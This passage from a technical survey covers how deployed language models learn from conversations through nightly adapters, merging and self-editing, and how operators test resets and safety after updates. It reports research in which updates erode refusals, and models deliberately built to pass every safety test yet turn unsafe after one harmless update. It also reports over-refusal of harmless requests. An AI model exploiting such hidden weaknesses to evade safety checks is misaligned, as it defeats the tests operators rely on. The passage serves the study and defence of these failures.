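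The model identifies the lessons itself, without human labels. The method limits their length and format but, by design, doesn't select the best ones. This is reasonable in a game, where falling into a hole is reliable evidence that the hole is there. But if a user gives a mistaken correction as feedback, no step in the loop would check it.

### One mistaken correction in a nightly system

In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains a private adapter overnight on the day's conversations. One of the paper's example lessons states that Python's standard library lacks hmac.new(), which programmers use to check that nobody has altered a message, and recommends hmac.digest() instead. In fact, both functions exist. The paper also lists the false claim among its example test facts, so a model that repeated it would have scored a point.

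Those conversations were simulated, but suppose a real user makes this claim on Monday:

| Stage | What happens to the claim | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The assistant accepts it | The assistant runs hmac.new() and shows that it works |
| Logging | The transcript joins the training material | The user excludes the session |
| Reflection | Another model reads the transcript three times and lists facts; the system keeps whatever any reading finds | Someone checks the claim against the documentation |
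| Synthesis | The same model writes 20 short practice conversations for each listed fact, or about 40 to 60 per idea, since the readings overlap | The system refuses to write examples for unconfirmed facts |
| Training | The adapter goes through all of them eight times, 320 to 480 exposures in total | The operator halts the run |
| Release | The new adapter passes a test made from the same transcript | The operator uses tests from an independent source |
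| Tuesday | The assistant avoids hmac.new(), with nothing in its context to explain why | The operator restores the old adapter, deletes the fact and retrains |

The first check is weaker than it looks. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that most of the ways models push back on false statements don't reliably make it clear to people that the statements are wrong. Reading the transcript three times doesn't help either, since each reading contains the same mistake.

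The best place to stop the claim is after reflection, when it is still one readable sentence. Synthesis turns it into dozens of conversations in which the assistant does the wrong thing without mentioning who made the claim. But the list of facts to review after reflection is long. Ten projects of four conversations each produced 9,198 entries, or about 230 per conversation. At ten seconds per entry, a user would need about 38 minutes to review the entries from one conversation. A compromise would be to ask the user only about claims that contradict the base model's own answers.

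This design makes the mistake fairly easy to undo, because each consolidation trains a fresh adapter on the complete list of facts. If the system kept training Monday's adapter instead, deleting the entry from the list would not remove its effect from the weights.

Dennis and colleagues compared consolidation with the repeated summarizing that coding assistants use when a conversation gets too long:

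| What the questions tested | No memory | Three rounds of summaries | Nightly adapter | Original conversation in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting preferences | 31.8% | 62.0% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Lessons from mistakes | 9.1% | 36.3% | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Project facts | 7.7% | 31.5% | 78.2% | 89.3% |
| All questions | 11.8% | 36.8% | 80.4% | 90.1% |

The adapter kept far more of the lessons than the summaries did, but it lost nearly a fifth of those that the full text preserved. The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative, a search tool over the stored transcripts. Dennis and colleagues also didn't measure whether consolidation harmed the model's general skills or its refusals of dangerous requests, and they recommend testing every adapter for both.

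### Merging adapters

An operator who already has an adapter for each user can merge several into one shared model without any further training:

W = W₀ + λ(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + …),

where W₀ is a base weight matrix, each ΔW is the change one adapter makes, and λ sets the strength.

The order of operations matters when averaging LoRA adapters because LoRA stores each change as a product, BA. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that averaging the products gives a different model from averaging the factors. For example, if each factor is a single number, an adapter with B = 1 and A = 1 makes the same change, +1, as an adapter with B = −1 and A = −1. Their average should therefore be +1, but averaging the factors gives B = 0 and A = 0, so the merged adapter does nothing.

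Even a correctly computed merge can damage existing skills. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, merged four public adapters, for math, code, general language and medicine, into an eight-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Model | School math | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| No merge | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Four adapters at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Four adapters at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |

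Halving the strength recovered the loss in math but not all of the loss in programming. The math adapter's change was about ten times as large as each of the others, so it probably dominated the sum. Similarly, a heavily trained user adapter could dominate a merge of many lightly trained ones.

Aharon and colleagues first checked that each adapter belonged to the right base model and made a measurable change. Only 6 of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed. Including a single adapter made for the previous Llama version increased the loss in math from 9.2 to 21.7 points. An operator's own adapters should have better records, but old ones would fail the same check after the operator upgraded the base model.

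These checks filter out broken adapters but don't catch bad content. Aharon and colleagues point out that a harmful adapter can pass both, and nobody can find the false claim about hmac.new() or a customer's secret by reading an adapter. Whoever chooses the adapters and their strengths therefore decides what everyone gets, without seeing most of it. Sometimes the choice follows a formula, as in *MTA* (2025), which starts each new user with a blend of adapters from the two most similar users in its bank, so one person's habits can pass directly to a stranger.

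### Repeated self-editing

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. The researchers gave the model a passage and had it write a list of implications, called a *self-edit*. They trained a LoRA adapter on the self-edit, and the updated model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. For each passage, they kept the best of five self-edits and trained the model to write similar ones.

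The base model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5%, the model's first attempts at self-edits (lists of the passage's implications) gave 39.7%, and two rounds of practice raised this to 47.0%. Questions with known answers were used to judge which self-edits were good. A user's conversation comes with no such questions, so a live service would train the model on its own lists of implications without checking them.

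When Zweiger and colleagues applied eight self-edits in a row, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reports much worse results over 100 passages, with SEAL scoring 13.7% right after the updates and retaining only 1.3% at the end. A method that also rewarded the model for remembering earlier passages kept its retention nearly steady.

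Learning passages one after another seems to hurt accuracy more than the number of passages does. When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on 200 passages together, it still scored 43.8%. Other experiments support this. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model that learned facts in turn from repeated statements kept 1% of the earlier ones. More varied examples helped, but accuracy stayed below 50% after twenty facts. Replaying old material also helps, as it did in *In-Cell Learning*.

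*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) uses a gate that measures how much each self-edit makes the model forget. If the forgetting is within a set budget, the system applies the whole edit. Otherwise, it looks for the largest fraction of the edit that fits the budget, and rejects the edit if even a small fraction exceeds it. A gate that counted wrong answers to questions about earlier passages did better than gates based on the model's confidence or drift. However, the main results compare the gates with one another rather than with ungated edits, and each sequence had only eight edits. The gate also protects old knowledge but doesn't check whether the new knowledge is true.

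### Reviewed steps or continuous updates

The strongest argument for a separate consolidation step is that someone can stop it. If an assistant updates its weights during the conversation, the claim about hmac.new() affects the next answer before anyone can look at it. The forgetting results are a second argument, since a periodic step can train on everything together. But a schedule alone doesn't provide review. No person approves the changes in Hope, whose slow blocks update at fixed intervals, or in *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), which proposes pauses in which a model moves recent memories into slower parameters using text it generates itself.

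Review can also miss damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing*, made 1,000 edits to a model with LoRA, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, didn't change. Yet the model had become worse at deciding when to rely on a supplied passage over its own memory. In the quarter of these decisions where it was most confident, its error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. A reviewer who checked only general accuracy would have approved every edit. Automatic reviewers can also reject good updates. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that AI judges often preferred a model's original answer to one it had corrected only because of user feedback.

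Delaying updates also has a drawback, because the project may have changed by the time an update is ready. With a weekly release, a correction takes three and a half days on average to reach the model, plus the time for review. Cursor's five-hour cycle cuts the average wait to two and a half hours, and continuous systems such as CLaaS can respond sooner.

Keeping recent corrections as text until the next reviewed update can avoid much of the delay, because the user who made the correction benefits immediately. The text is also worth keeping after the update when exact details matter, because the nightly adapters lost so much. For a model that many people share, this approach seems clearly better than continuous updating, since other users gain little from receiving an unchecked correction a few days earlier. The case is weaker for a private adapter, where a mistake mostly affects the person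 who made it and few users will spend 38 minutes a night on review.

Training on everything together, or retraining after a deletion, requires the operator to keep the old material. An operator that promises to discard each session's material can't do this. It can either accept that the model will lose more of what it learned earlier or ask users which sessions it may keep.

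## Testing whether a change was temporary

A log entry for a reset shows only that the reset code ran. Some adapted state may have survived, or may already have been written into weights that the reset doesn't restore. To check, the operator can ask the model the same questions before a session, after it and after the reset, and compare the answers with those of a copy that never updated.

### Three measurements and a matched run

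The basic test has six steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of test prompts, called *probes*, and fix the sampling settings and the scoring rule.
2. Save the model's complete state and run the probes several times, to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
3. Run the session with updates switched on.
4. Run the probes again on a copy with updates frozen, so that the probes don't become training data.
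5. Reset the adapted state, clear the context, and run the probes a third time.
6. Repeat the whole sequence with updates switched off and everything else the same. This is the *matched run*.

Step 2 matters because a model can return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, for instance because each is processed in a batch with other users' requests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found such fluctuations when they repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks.

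Suppose the behavior of interest is agreeing with a user's mistaken claim, and the invented results are:

| | Before | After the session | After the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on | 5% | 14% | 7% |
| Updates off | 5% | 8% | 5% |

The rate rose by nine points with updates on. In the matched run, with updates off, it still rose by three points because the conversation itself was in the context. The updates therefore added six points, two of which remained after the reset. Without the matched run, the operator would have attributed all nine points to the updates. A matched run also helps detect changes that adaptation didn't cause, such as those from new server software installed between two measurements.

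The two runs are harder to match when the model writes part of the conversation, because an updated model soon gives different replies. Schulz (2026) had this problem in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, which used pairs of identical small models playing a two-step game. Both models in a pair received the same rewards, but only one model's answers determined them. The models that controlled the rewards gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while their partners gave it in only 634, so the two groups had trained on different answers. In a second experiment, Schulz trained both models on the same prewritten answers.

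An operator can similarly replay one saved conversation in both runs. This isolates the effect of the updates, but it also prevents the model from learning from its own altered replies, so a live test is still necessary.

### Separating the text from the weights

After a session, the model's behavior can differ because it can still read the conversation or because its weights have changed. Clearing both at once can't show which was responsible. The operator therefore needs four copies of the model from the end of the session, with the history present or absent and the adapted state kept or reset. Suppose the operator in the invented example has since repaired the reset, so that it now clears all the adapted state, and the four copies give these rates:

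| | State reset | State kept |
|---|---|---|
| History absent | 5% | 9% |
| History present | 8% | 14% |

Here the text alone adds three points and the weights alone add four. Together they add nine, so two points appear only when both are present. Other patterns call for different responses:

| Where the rate is high | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only where the history is present | The text in the context | Clear the context; a weight reset won't help |
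| Only where the state is kept | The updated weights | Reset the weights; a new conversation won't help |
| Only where both are present | The updates changed how the model uses the text | Test the two together, since neither looks harmful alone |
| Everywhere, including where both are absent | An incomplete reset, or a change stored somewhere else | Compare with the matched run and a freshly loaded model |

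The condition that keeps the conversation history but resets the state is easy to get wrong. The attention cache holds values computed with the adapted weights, so the system has to discard it and reread the conversation with the reset weights. Updates have to stay off during the reread, or the model will learn the conversation again. But a test-time training layer normally updates whenever it reads, so turning updates off may put the model in a mode it was never trained in. A bad score in this condition might only mean that the model depends on its updates.

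Zou and Donz (2026), in *LARC*, ran a two-by-two test of this kind on a small adapter attached to a frozen one-billion-parameter model. The model predicted how 3,321 automated software checks for two programming projects, NumPy and pandas, would turn out. The "history" was up to two completed cases in the prompt. The scores below measure the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better:

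| | Adapter reset | Adapter updates kept |
|---|---|---|
| No past cases | 0.1286 | 0.1726 |
| Past cases in the prompt | 0.1274 | 0.1808 |

Keeping the updates made predictions worse with or without the past cases. The cases made little difference, and whether they helped or hurt varied among the three training runs.

In a different task, the same kind of adapter had to choose the right program out of four after two updates. Keeping the updates lowered the error from 54.0% to 29.3%. As a control, Zou and Donz shuffled the feedback, so that the adapter made the same number of updates but learned nothing true, and the error rose to 57.7%. The improvement therefore came from the content of the feedback and not merely from disturbing the weights.

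### Resetting between items or adapting throughout

A model that does well at the end of a long stream may have learned from the latest item, from everything before it, or from nothing at all if the last items were easy. To separate these, the operator runs the same items twice, once with a reset before each item and once with the state carried through:

gain on item t = score with carried state − score after a reset.

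*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for agents that keep text or notes instead of changing their weights. An item's difficulty affects both scores equally, so it cancels out. A lucky order of items can look like learning, so the paper also averages over five runs, which may present the items in different orders.

*Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a single weight update with updates carried through the whole stream, using 32 passages of ordinary text. One update on the start of a passage lowered the loss on the next part by 0.063 nats. Carrying updates through the whole stream lowered the loss on that part by 0.384 nats, about six times as much, so most of the improvement came from accumulated updates. Someone who saw only the larger figure might wrongly conclude that the model learns a lot from a single short message.

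A large gain from keeping the updates can also mean that the reset version is poor. Zou and Donz trained their adapter's starting values in two ways, and keeping the updates lowered the error by 36.7 points with the first and 24.7 with the second. But 7.3 points of that 12-point difference arose because the first adapter did worse when reset. Operators should report the scores with and without resetting, as well as the difference.

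One pair of runs may not be enough. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, compared persistent and reset versions of five research agents, again without changing any weights. On a measure of how soon the agents found good solutions, the persistent versions gained between 3.0 and 21.3 points on average. When they repeated the comparison three times for one agent, its gains varied by up to 7.1 points. The larger gains look reliable, but more runs are needed to confirm the smaller ones.

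The operator also has to decide in advance what counts as one item. *AhaBench* (2026) resets its puzzle-solving agents before each series of seven stories, because the same stories recur in other series and anything carried over could reveal their solutions.

### Lower loss without recall

Even a careful comparison can support the wrong conclusion if it measures the wrong thing. Song and colleagues noticed that papers on test-time training mostly report loss or benchmark scores, which other people then cite as evidence that an assistant can remember its users. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

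| Level | What the evaluation shows |
|---|---|
| S: stream or domain adaptation | The model does better on nearby text, on similar material or on the task it is practicing |
| B: bridge | The model can store or compress information in its changing state, but nobody has fully tested whether it uses sparse information from a user later |
| D: deployment-time learning | Something a user said once changes later behavior after the original text is gone, including when the question is reworded, delayed or in conflict with older information |

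One review screened 41 papers available by April 2026 and classified 24 of them. Ten provided S-level evidence or fell between S and B, including the papers on TTT layers and LaCT. Eight reached B, including those on TTT-E2E and SEAL. The other six were benchmarks that test for D-level behavior, so none of the 18 methods papers demonstrated it, though many never claimed to. Only one person did the classifying, and eight cases were borderline, but moving them between S and B wouldn't change the result for D.

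Song and colleagues then tested whether lower loss implies recall. They invented access codes, such as "lixume-235" for the "novari-archive", and showed three Qwen3 models one sentence at a time. Each model took a single gradient step on a LoRA adapter. They then removed the sentence and asked for the code directly, in different words, and after a delay, with 48 questions of each kind.

| Model | Change in loss on the sentence | Change in loss on the answer | Correct: direct | Correct: reworded | Correct: delayed |
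|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | −1.151 | −0.674 | 0/48 | 0/48 | 0/48 |
| 4 billion | −1.218 | −0.529 | 0/48 | 0/48 | 0/48 |
| 8 billion | −0.966 | −0.504 | 0/48 | 0/48 | 0/48 |

The questions were answerable, since the smallest model got all 48 right when a search tool put the sentence back in the prompt. The updates had made the correct answers more likely. For one code, the loss fell from 5.29 to 4.70, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 0.5% to 0.9%. But the models always wrote the most likely next token, and something other than the correct answer was still more likely, so a typical answer was "1234567890".

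Lower loss, even on the exact answer, therefore doesn't prove lasting memory. The experiment doesn't rule out memory from weight updates, because it tested only one family of models and one very small update. Zero successes out of 48 is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

The opposite mistake matters more to someone checking a reset. If the model can't repeat what a user told it, that doesn't mean the user's text left no trace. Song and colleagues tried stronger updates on the smallest model and also asked 144 unrelated questions, whose answers should have stayed the same:

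| Update | Codes recalled when asked directly | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0/48 | 141/144 |
| 4 steps | 0/48 | 135/144 |
| 4 steps, larger adapter | 0/48 | 131/144 |
| 16 steps | 35/48 | 14/144 |

After four steps with the larger adapter, the model could not recall any of the codes, but 13 of its 144 unrelated answers had changed. By the time it could recall most of the codes, it had lost nearly everything else. An operator who tests a reset only by asking the model for the user's secret would miss this kind of damage.

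A better check is to compare the probabilities that the reset model and a fresh copy assign to the secret. Chauvin and colleagues found that the probabilities for a single output token were often enough to detect one step of ordinary fine-tuning, although LoRA changes were harder to detect with every method they tried. Checking this way every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test of 100 algebra questions. The check shows only that something changed, so the operator still needs behavioral probes to find out whether the change matters.

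### How many answers the test needs

Small samples can easily hide a change in a rare behavior. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to tell two models apart. For yes-or-no behavior with separate, independent answers in each condition, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the *power*) of detecting a real difference. To tell a rate of 5% from 10%:

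n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 432 answers per condition.

The four cells of the two-by-two design would need a total of 1,728 answers. Smaller differences require far more. Detecting the two-point difference that remained after the reset in the first example, 7% instead of 5%, would take about 2,210 answers per condition. Establishing that text and weights have a joint effect also takes more answers. If the rate is 5% in three cells and 10% only where both are present, the operator needs about 730 answers per cell.

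Asking the same questions in every condition usually reduces these numbers, because some questions are harder than others for any version of the model. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software for such comparisons, including McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which two conditions disagree. If 21 answers change from good to bad after a session and none change the other way, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance is about one in a million. If the changes are nearly balanced, the test shows no significant difference, even though many individual answers changed.

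Answers from the same user aren't independent, so the test needs more of them. With m answers per user and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten answers per user and a correlation of 0.2, it rises from 432 to about 1,210 answers, which takes 121 users. In a study of AI code editing with 13 repeats per task, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports factors from 2.4 to 12.4. The operator should also repeat the adaptation session, because 432 answers from one adapted model are good evidence about that model but little evidence about what the next session would produce.

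Testing many behaviors makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent probes and a 5% threshold for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to change when nothing has. Holm's method, which is also in Chandrahas's software, corrects for this by using stricter thresholds. The strongest of the 20 results must meet a threshold of 0.25%, the next 0.26%, and so on.

Finding no difference doesn't prove that a reset worked. If a model shows a behavior in 5% of 432 answers both before the session and after the reset, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −3 to +3 percentage points. The operator should decide beforehand how large a leftover effect would be acceptable and collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

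### Side effects, delayed effects and differences between users

The probes should cover more than the subject of the session. Someone testing an assistant used for a week on tax forms should also ask it about cooking, arithmetic and French grammar, and run the safety probes. A collapse score can be monitored continuously between full tests, but it wouldn't detect the 13 changed answers in Song and colleagues' experiment.

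Measuring immediately after a reset can miss effects that appear only when the model learns again. Low-rank adapters with different factors but the same product, like those in the merging example, give the same answers but can learn differently. In an example from Zou and Donz, each factor is a single number. The product is 0 both when A = 1 and B = 0 and when A = 2 and B = 0, but after the same training step, it moves four times as far in the second case.

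Schulz found a hidden effect of this kind in a trained model. After the game, Schulz cleared the prompts and reset the optimizers, so that only the weights carried over, and then taught every model a new task. In all eight pairs, the models whose rewards had depended on their answers learned faster than their partners. On two of the four versions of the task, they started 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points behind but were 9.7 and 12.2 points ahead after four updates, so testing their answers only before the new task would have been misleading. The models were small and the games simple. Restoring every weight would have erased the difference, but a partial reset or a nightly consolidation might not have.

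To look for such effects, the operator can extend the earlier comparison with a freshly loaded model. Both copies update on the same text, and the operator then runs the probes on each. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends stating in any such comparison whether the optimizer's values and any averaged weights were carried over or reset. To trace the later effects of a single update, the operator can keep it in one copy, undo it in another and give both the same inputs from then on. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses paired experiments of this kind with image classifiers.

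To test for leaks between users, the operator adapts the model on an invented fact from one account, asks about it from another, and compares the probability of the answer with a fresh model's. Song and colleagues also suggest a deletion test, in which the operator deletes a user's fact and checks that the model no longer uses it and that unrelated behavior is intact. For corrections, they count an answer as right only if it contains the new information and leaves out the old. A looser rule would have passed answers such as "revok-247, not lixume-235", which still reveal the code the user replaced.

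As with private adapters, opposite changes can cancel out in an average. In Zou and Donz's study, keeping the updates slightly improved predictions for NumPy, from 0.0300 to 0.0273, but made those for pandas much worse, from 0.2248 to 0.3343. To tell whether users differ, the operator has to allow for sampling noise. With 50 answers per user before the session, 50 after the reset and a rate near 10%, noise alone gives the measured changes a standard deviation of about six points. If the observed standard deviation is ten points, the standard deviation of the real changes is about eight (√(10² − 6²)), so many users' models have changed even if the average hasn't.

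## Checking safety when the model will go on changing

Before release, a developer usually tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests and protects private information. The results apply to one set of weights. Every later update produces a slightly different model, so the policy for keeping or erasing updates determines how well the results apply to the model people use.

### What a test before release covers

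If the model resets completely after every sequence, each request starts from the weights the developer tested. But the model may update before or while it answers, so safety tests have to run with updates switched on. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) measured the share of harmful requests that open models answered at least once in ten tries. Updating on the user's plain request alone raised the average share from 4% to 17%, with almost no change in the largest models.

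If updates last for a session, the developer can test complete sessions. If 300 independent test sessions, each run to the maximum length, produce no harmful answers, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such sessions would produce one. This limit also applies to later users if their conversations resemble the test ones, because their sessions start from the same weights. Testing only the first turn isn't enough. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that, in four small open models, keeping updates across turns raised harmful compliance by an average of 13 percentage points over matched runs without updates.

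When updates last beyond the session, the first update changes the model that was tested. Each session then starts from a state that depends on earlier ones, so 300 sessions without a safety failure in March are not a random sample of what will happen in June. With private adapters, each user's model changes separately. With a pooled model, the operator can check each new version before releasing it, as Cursor does, but the result applies only to that version.

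### Why good answers can't guarantee safety after an update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that a model can pass every test and still become unsafe after a small update on harmless data. They call a model *statically aligned* if it never gives any answer on a list of forbidden ones. It is *robustly aligned* for some update data if this remains true after one step of gradient descent on those data, whatever the size of the step. For any list and any update data, a model can be statically aligned without being robustly aligned, and no test of outputs alone can distinguish such a model from a robustly aligned one, even with unlimited questions.

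The proof relies on the effect in Zou and Donz's example, where two adapters with different factors but the same product give the same answers, yet change by different amounts after the same training step. A large network has many more ways to produce the same outputs from different weights, and Bakman and colleagues show that for any forbidden answer, the weights can be chosen so that the model gives that answer after the next update. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers a model can start giving after a single step has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters.

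Both theorems assume that the network has more hidden parameters than it needs, and they exclude some degenerate cases. They prove that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. The definition also requires safety after steps of any length, while a deployer may need it for only one small learning rate.

Bakman and colleagues then deliberately built language models with this weakness and compared them with ordinary ones. The table gives the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before and after a single update on harmless data.

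| Model | Before | After a step on general instructions | After a step on math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Llama, specially built | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, specially built | 94.8% | 4.4% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the specially built Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one. The ordinary Llama barely changed, while the ordinary Mistral lost four to seven points on this set of harmful requests and less than three on two others.

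Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such extreme weakness is common in normally trained models. They also couldn't produce it with a step a tenth as long, because the models either failed the tests before the step or didn't change after it. Sudden failure therefore seems a remote risk if the operator trained the model or trusts whoever did, and a more serious risk if the weights came from an unknown source. Later experiments show that gradual loss of safety is common in ordinary models.

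Before release, the operator can run the safety tests on copies of the model that have received realistic updates, as well as on the model itself. The update data should resemble what the system will learn from in use, since testing only updates on math problems would have missed most of the built models' weakness.

### Certifying a range of weights

An operator who can inspect the weights can sometimes guarantee that a property will survive later updates. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around the tested weights in which every model has a stated property, such as at least 90% accuracy on an old task. Any update that stays inside the region preserves the property, regardless of the data, the training method or the number of earlier updates.

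The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The procedure is:

1. Choose a box that contains the tested weights.
2. Pass each test example through the network using the whole range of each weight, which gives a range for every output.
3. Assume the worst case, with the lowest possible score for the correct answer and the highest for every other answer, and count how many examples the model still gets right.
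4. Adjust the limits to make the box as large as possible while the worst-case result meets the requirement.
5. During use, return any parameter that leaves its range to the nearest limit.

An invented filter blocks a request if 2a − b is positive, where a and b are two features of the request. A request with a = 1 and b = 0.5 scores 1.5, and one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.8 scores 0.2. If each of the weights, 2 and −1, can move by up to r, the second score can fall by as much as 1.3r, so the filter is certain to block both requests if r is below about 0.154. With r = 0.15, the first weight must stay between 1.85 and 2.15, and the second between −1.15 and −0.85.

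If an update moved the weights to 1.7 and −1.1, the second request would score −0.03 and pass the filter. Returning the first weight to 1.85 would raise the score to 0.045, so the filter would block the request again.

In deeper networks, the calculated ranges become much wider than the real ones. For example, if a later layer subtracts a hidden value between 0.9 and 1.1 from itself, the result is always 0, but the method treats the two copies as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the calculation may allow almost no change to the early layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a small network for recognizing digits, but in larger models they froze the earlier layers and certified only the final ones. In their language-model experiments, they certified a single layer that classified hate speech or sentiment.

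Test examples are only a sample, so the guarantee also needs a safety margin. With N examples and a failure rate between 0 and 1, the margin for 95% confidence is

√(log(20) / (2N)).

For 1,000 examples, this margin is 3.9 percentage points, so to promise a failure rate of at most 10%, the operator needs a worst-case rate of no more than 6.1% on the sample. The examples used for this final check should be different from those that shaped the box. The promise covers only requests from the same source as the sample, so it doesn't cover a new kind of dangerous request.

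The largest box may give the most room to parameters that hardly matter for the next task, so it isn't always the most useful. In one digit experiment, the model scored only 20% on the second task when it had to stay in the standard box. Using a small amount of data from that task to decide which parameters to leave free raised the score to 73%. Computing time was manageable at this scale: two tasks took about 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

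A realistic use for these results is a filter on top of a frozen model, where only the last layer learns during use. They could not be used to certify the refusals of a chatbot that updates an adapter across all its layers.

### Preserving safety training through later updates

Where no guarantee is available, the operator can at least slow the loss. Safety training is something a model can forget, like any other skill, and methods that prevent forgetting also help here. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, first gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then trained it on harmless math problems:

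| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Harmful requests answered | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| EWC | A penalty for changing weights that mattered for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| MagMax | A merge of the safety and math weights afterward | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| LwF | A penalty for representing the math problems differently from the safety-trained model | 2.7% | 20.4% |
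| A-GEM | A correction to any update that would increase the loss on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| DER | A penalty for departing from the safety-trained model's output scores on stored examples | 0.5% | 22.0% |

DER (dark experience replay) needed only 250 stored examples for 5,000 math problems. LwF (learning without forgetting) requires no stored safety data, which suits an operator who can't keep any, but it is less dependable than DER with unfiltered user data. When a fifth of the training examples were harmful, the model answered 55.6% of harmful requests with LwF and 3.5% with DER. The damage from ordinary training also depended on the task. Training on film reviews raised the share of harmful requests the model answered to only 6.2%.

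DER preserves the original model's behavior, including its faults. This explains an apparent conflict with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, who trained models on coding, German summaries and science questions in turn. They compared DER with training directly on stored safe answers, and also measured how often the models refused harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. These are averages over three task orders:

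| Method | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any task | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary training | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| DER | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Stored safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

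With DER, both models ended up close to where they started, which is good if the original model was well balanced. Training on safe answers made Mistral far less likely to help with harmful requests, but it then refused two-thirds of the harmless ones. Scores on the three tasks were similar with every method, so an operator who checked only task scores would have missed these differences.

With ordinary training, Llama's final rate of harmful compliance depended heavily on the order of the tasks, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1% across all six orders. Training on science questions first raised the rate to only 10.4%, but the rate averaged 47.7% when science questions came last. Testing each planned update separately on the original model can therefore badly underestimate the combined effect of the updates.

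Measuring the model's internal values can't replace these tests either. Earlier research linked refusal to one direction in those values. In Mistral, DER kept this direction almost unchanged, but the model answered 46.7% of harmful requests. Training on safe answers changed the direction much more, yet the model answered only 1.0% of those requests.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, combine protection with a rule for testing again. Their method finds the directions in an adapter's parameters that matter most for safety and removes most of each update along them. After each new subject, the system tests 200 harmful requests that it never trains on. If the refusal rate is more than 5% below its original level, the system trains briefly on safety examples and tests again. The table gives a combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias:

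| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Most of the benefit came from limiting the updates. Adding the test-and-repair rule raised the score after three subjects by only 1.5 points. The rule can also miss a large drop in safety. If a model originally refused 95% of harmful requests, a repair would start only when the measured rate fell below 90.25%. If the true rate fell to 92%, the model would give 60% more harmful answers, but a test on a sample of 200 requests would trigger a repair only about 18% of the time.

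The wording of the original safety training matters too. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that safety training lasted longer when it used explanations tailored to each request instead of a fixed refusal sentence. After further harmless training, models taught with tailored explanations gave harmful answers to 59% to 70% of dangerous requests, 16 to 19 percentage points less than models taught with fixed refusals. The models taught with tailored explanations still needed testing and repair.

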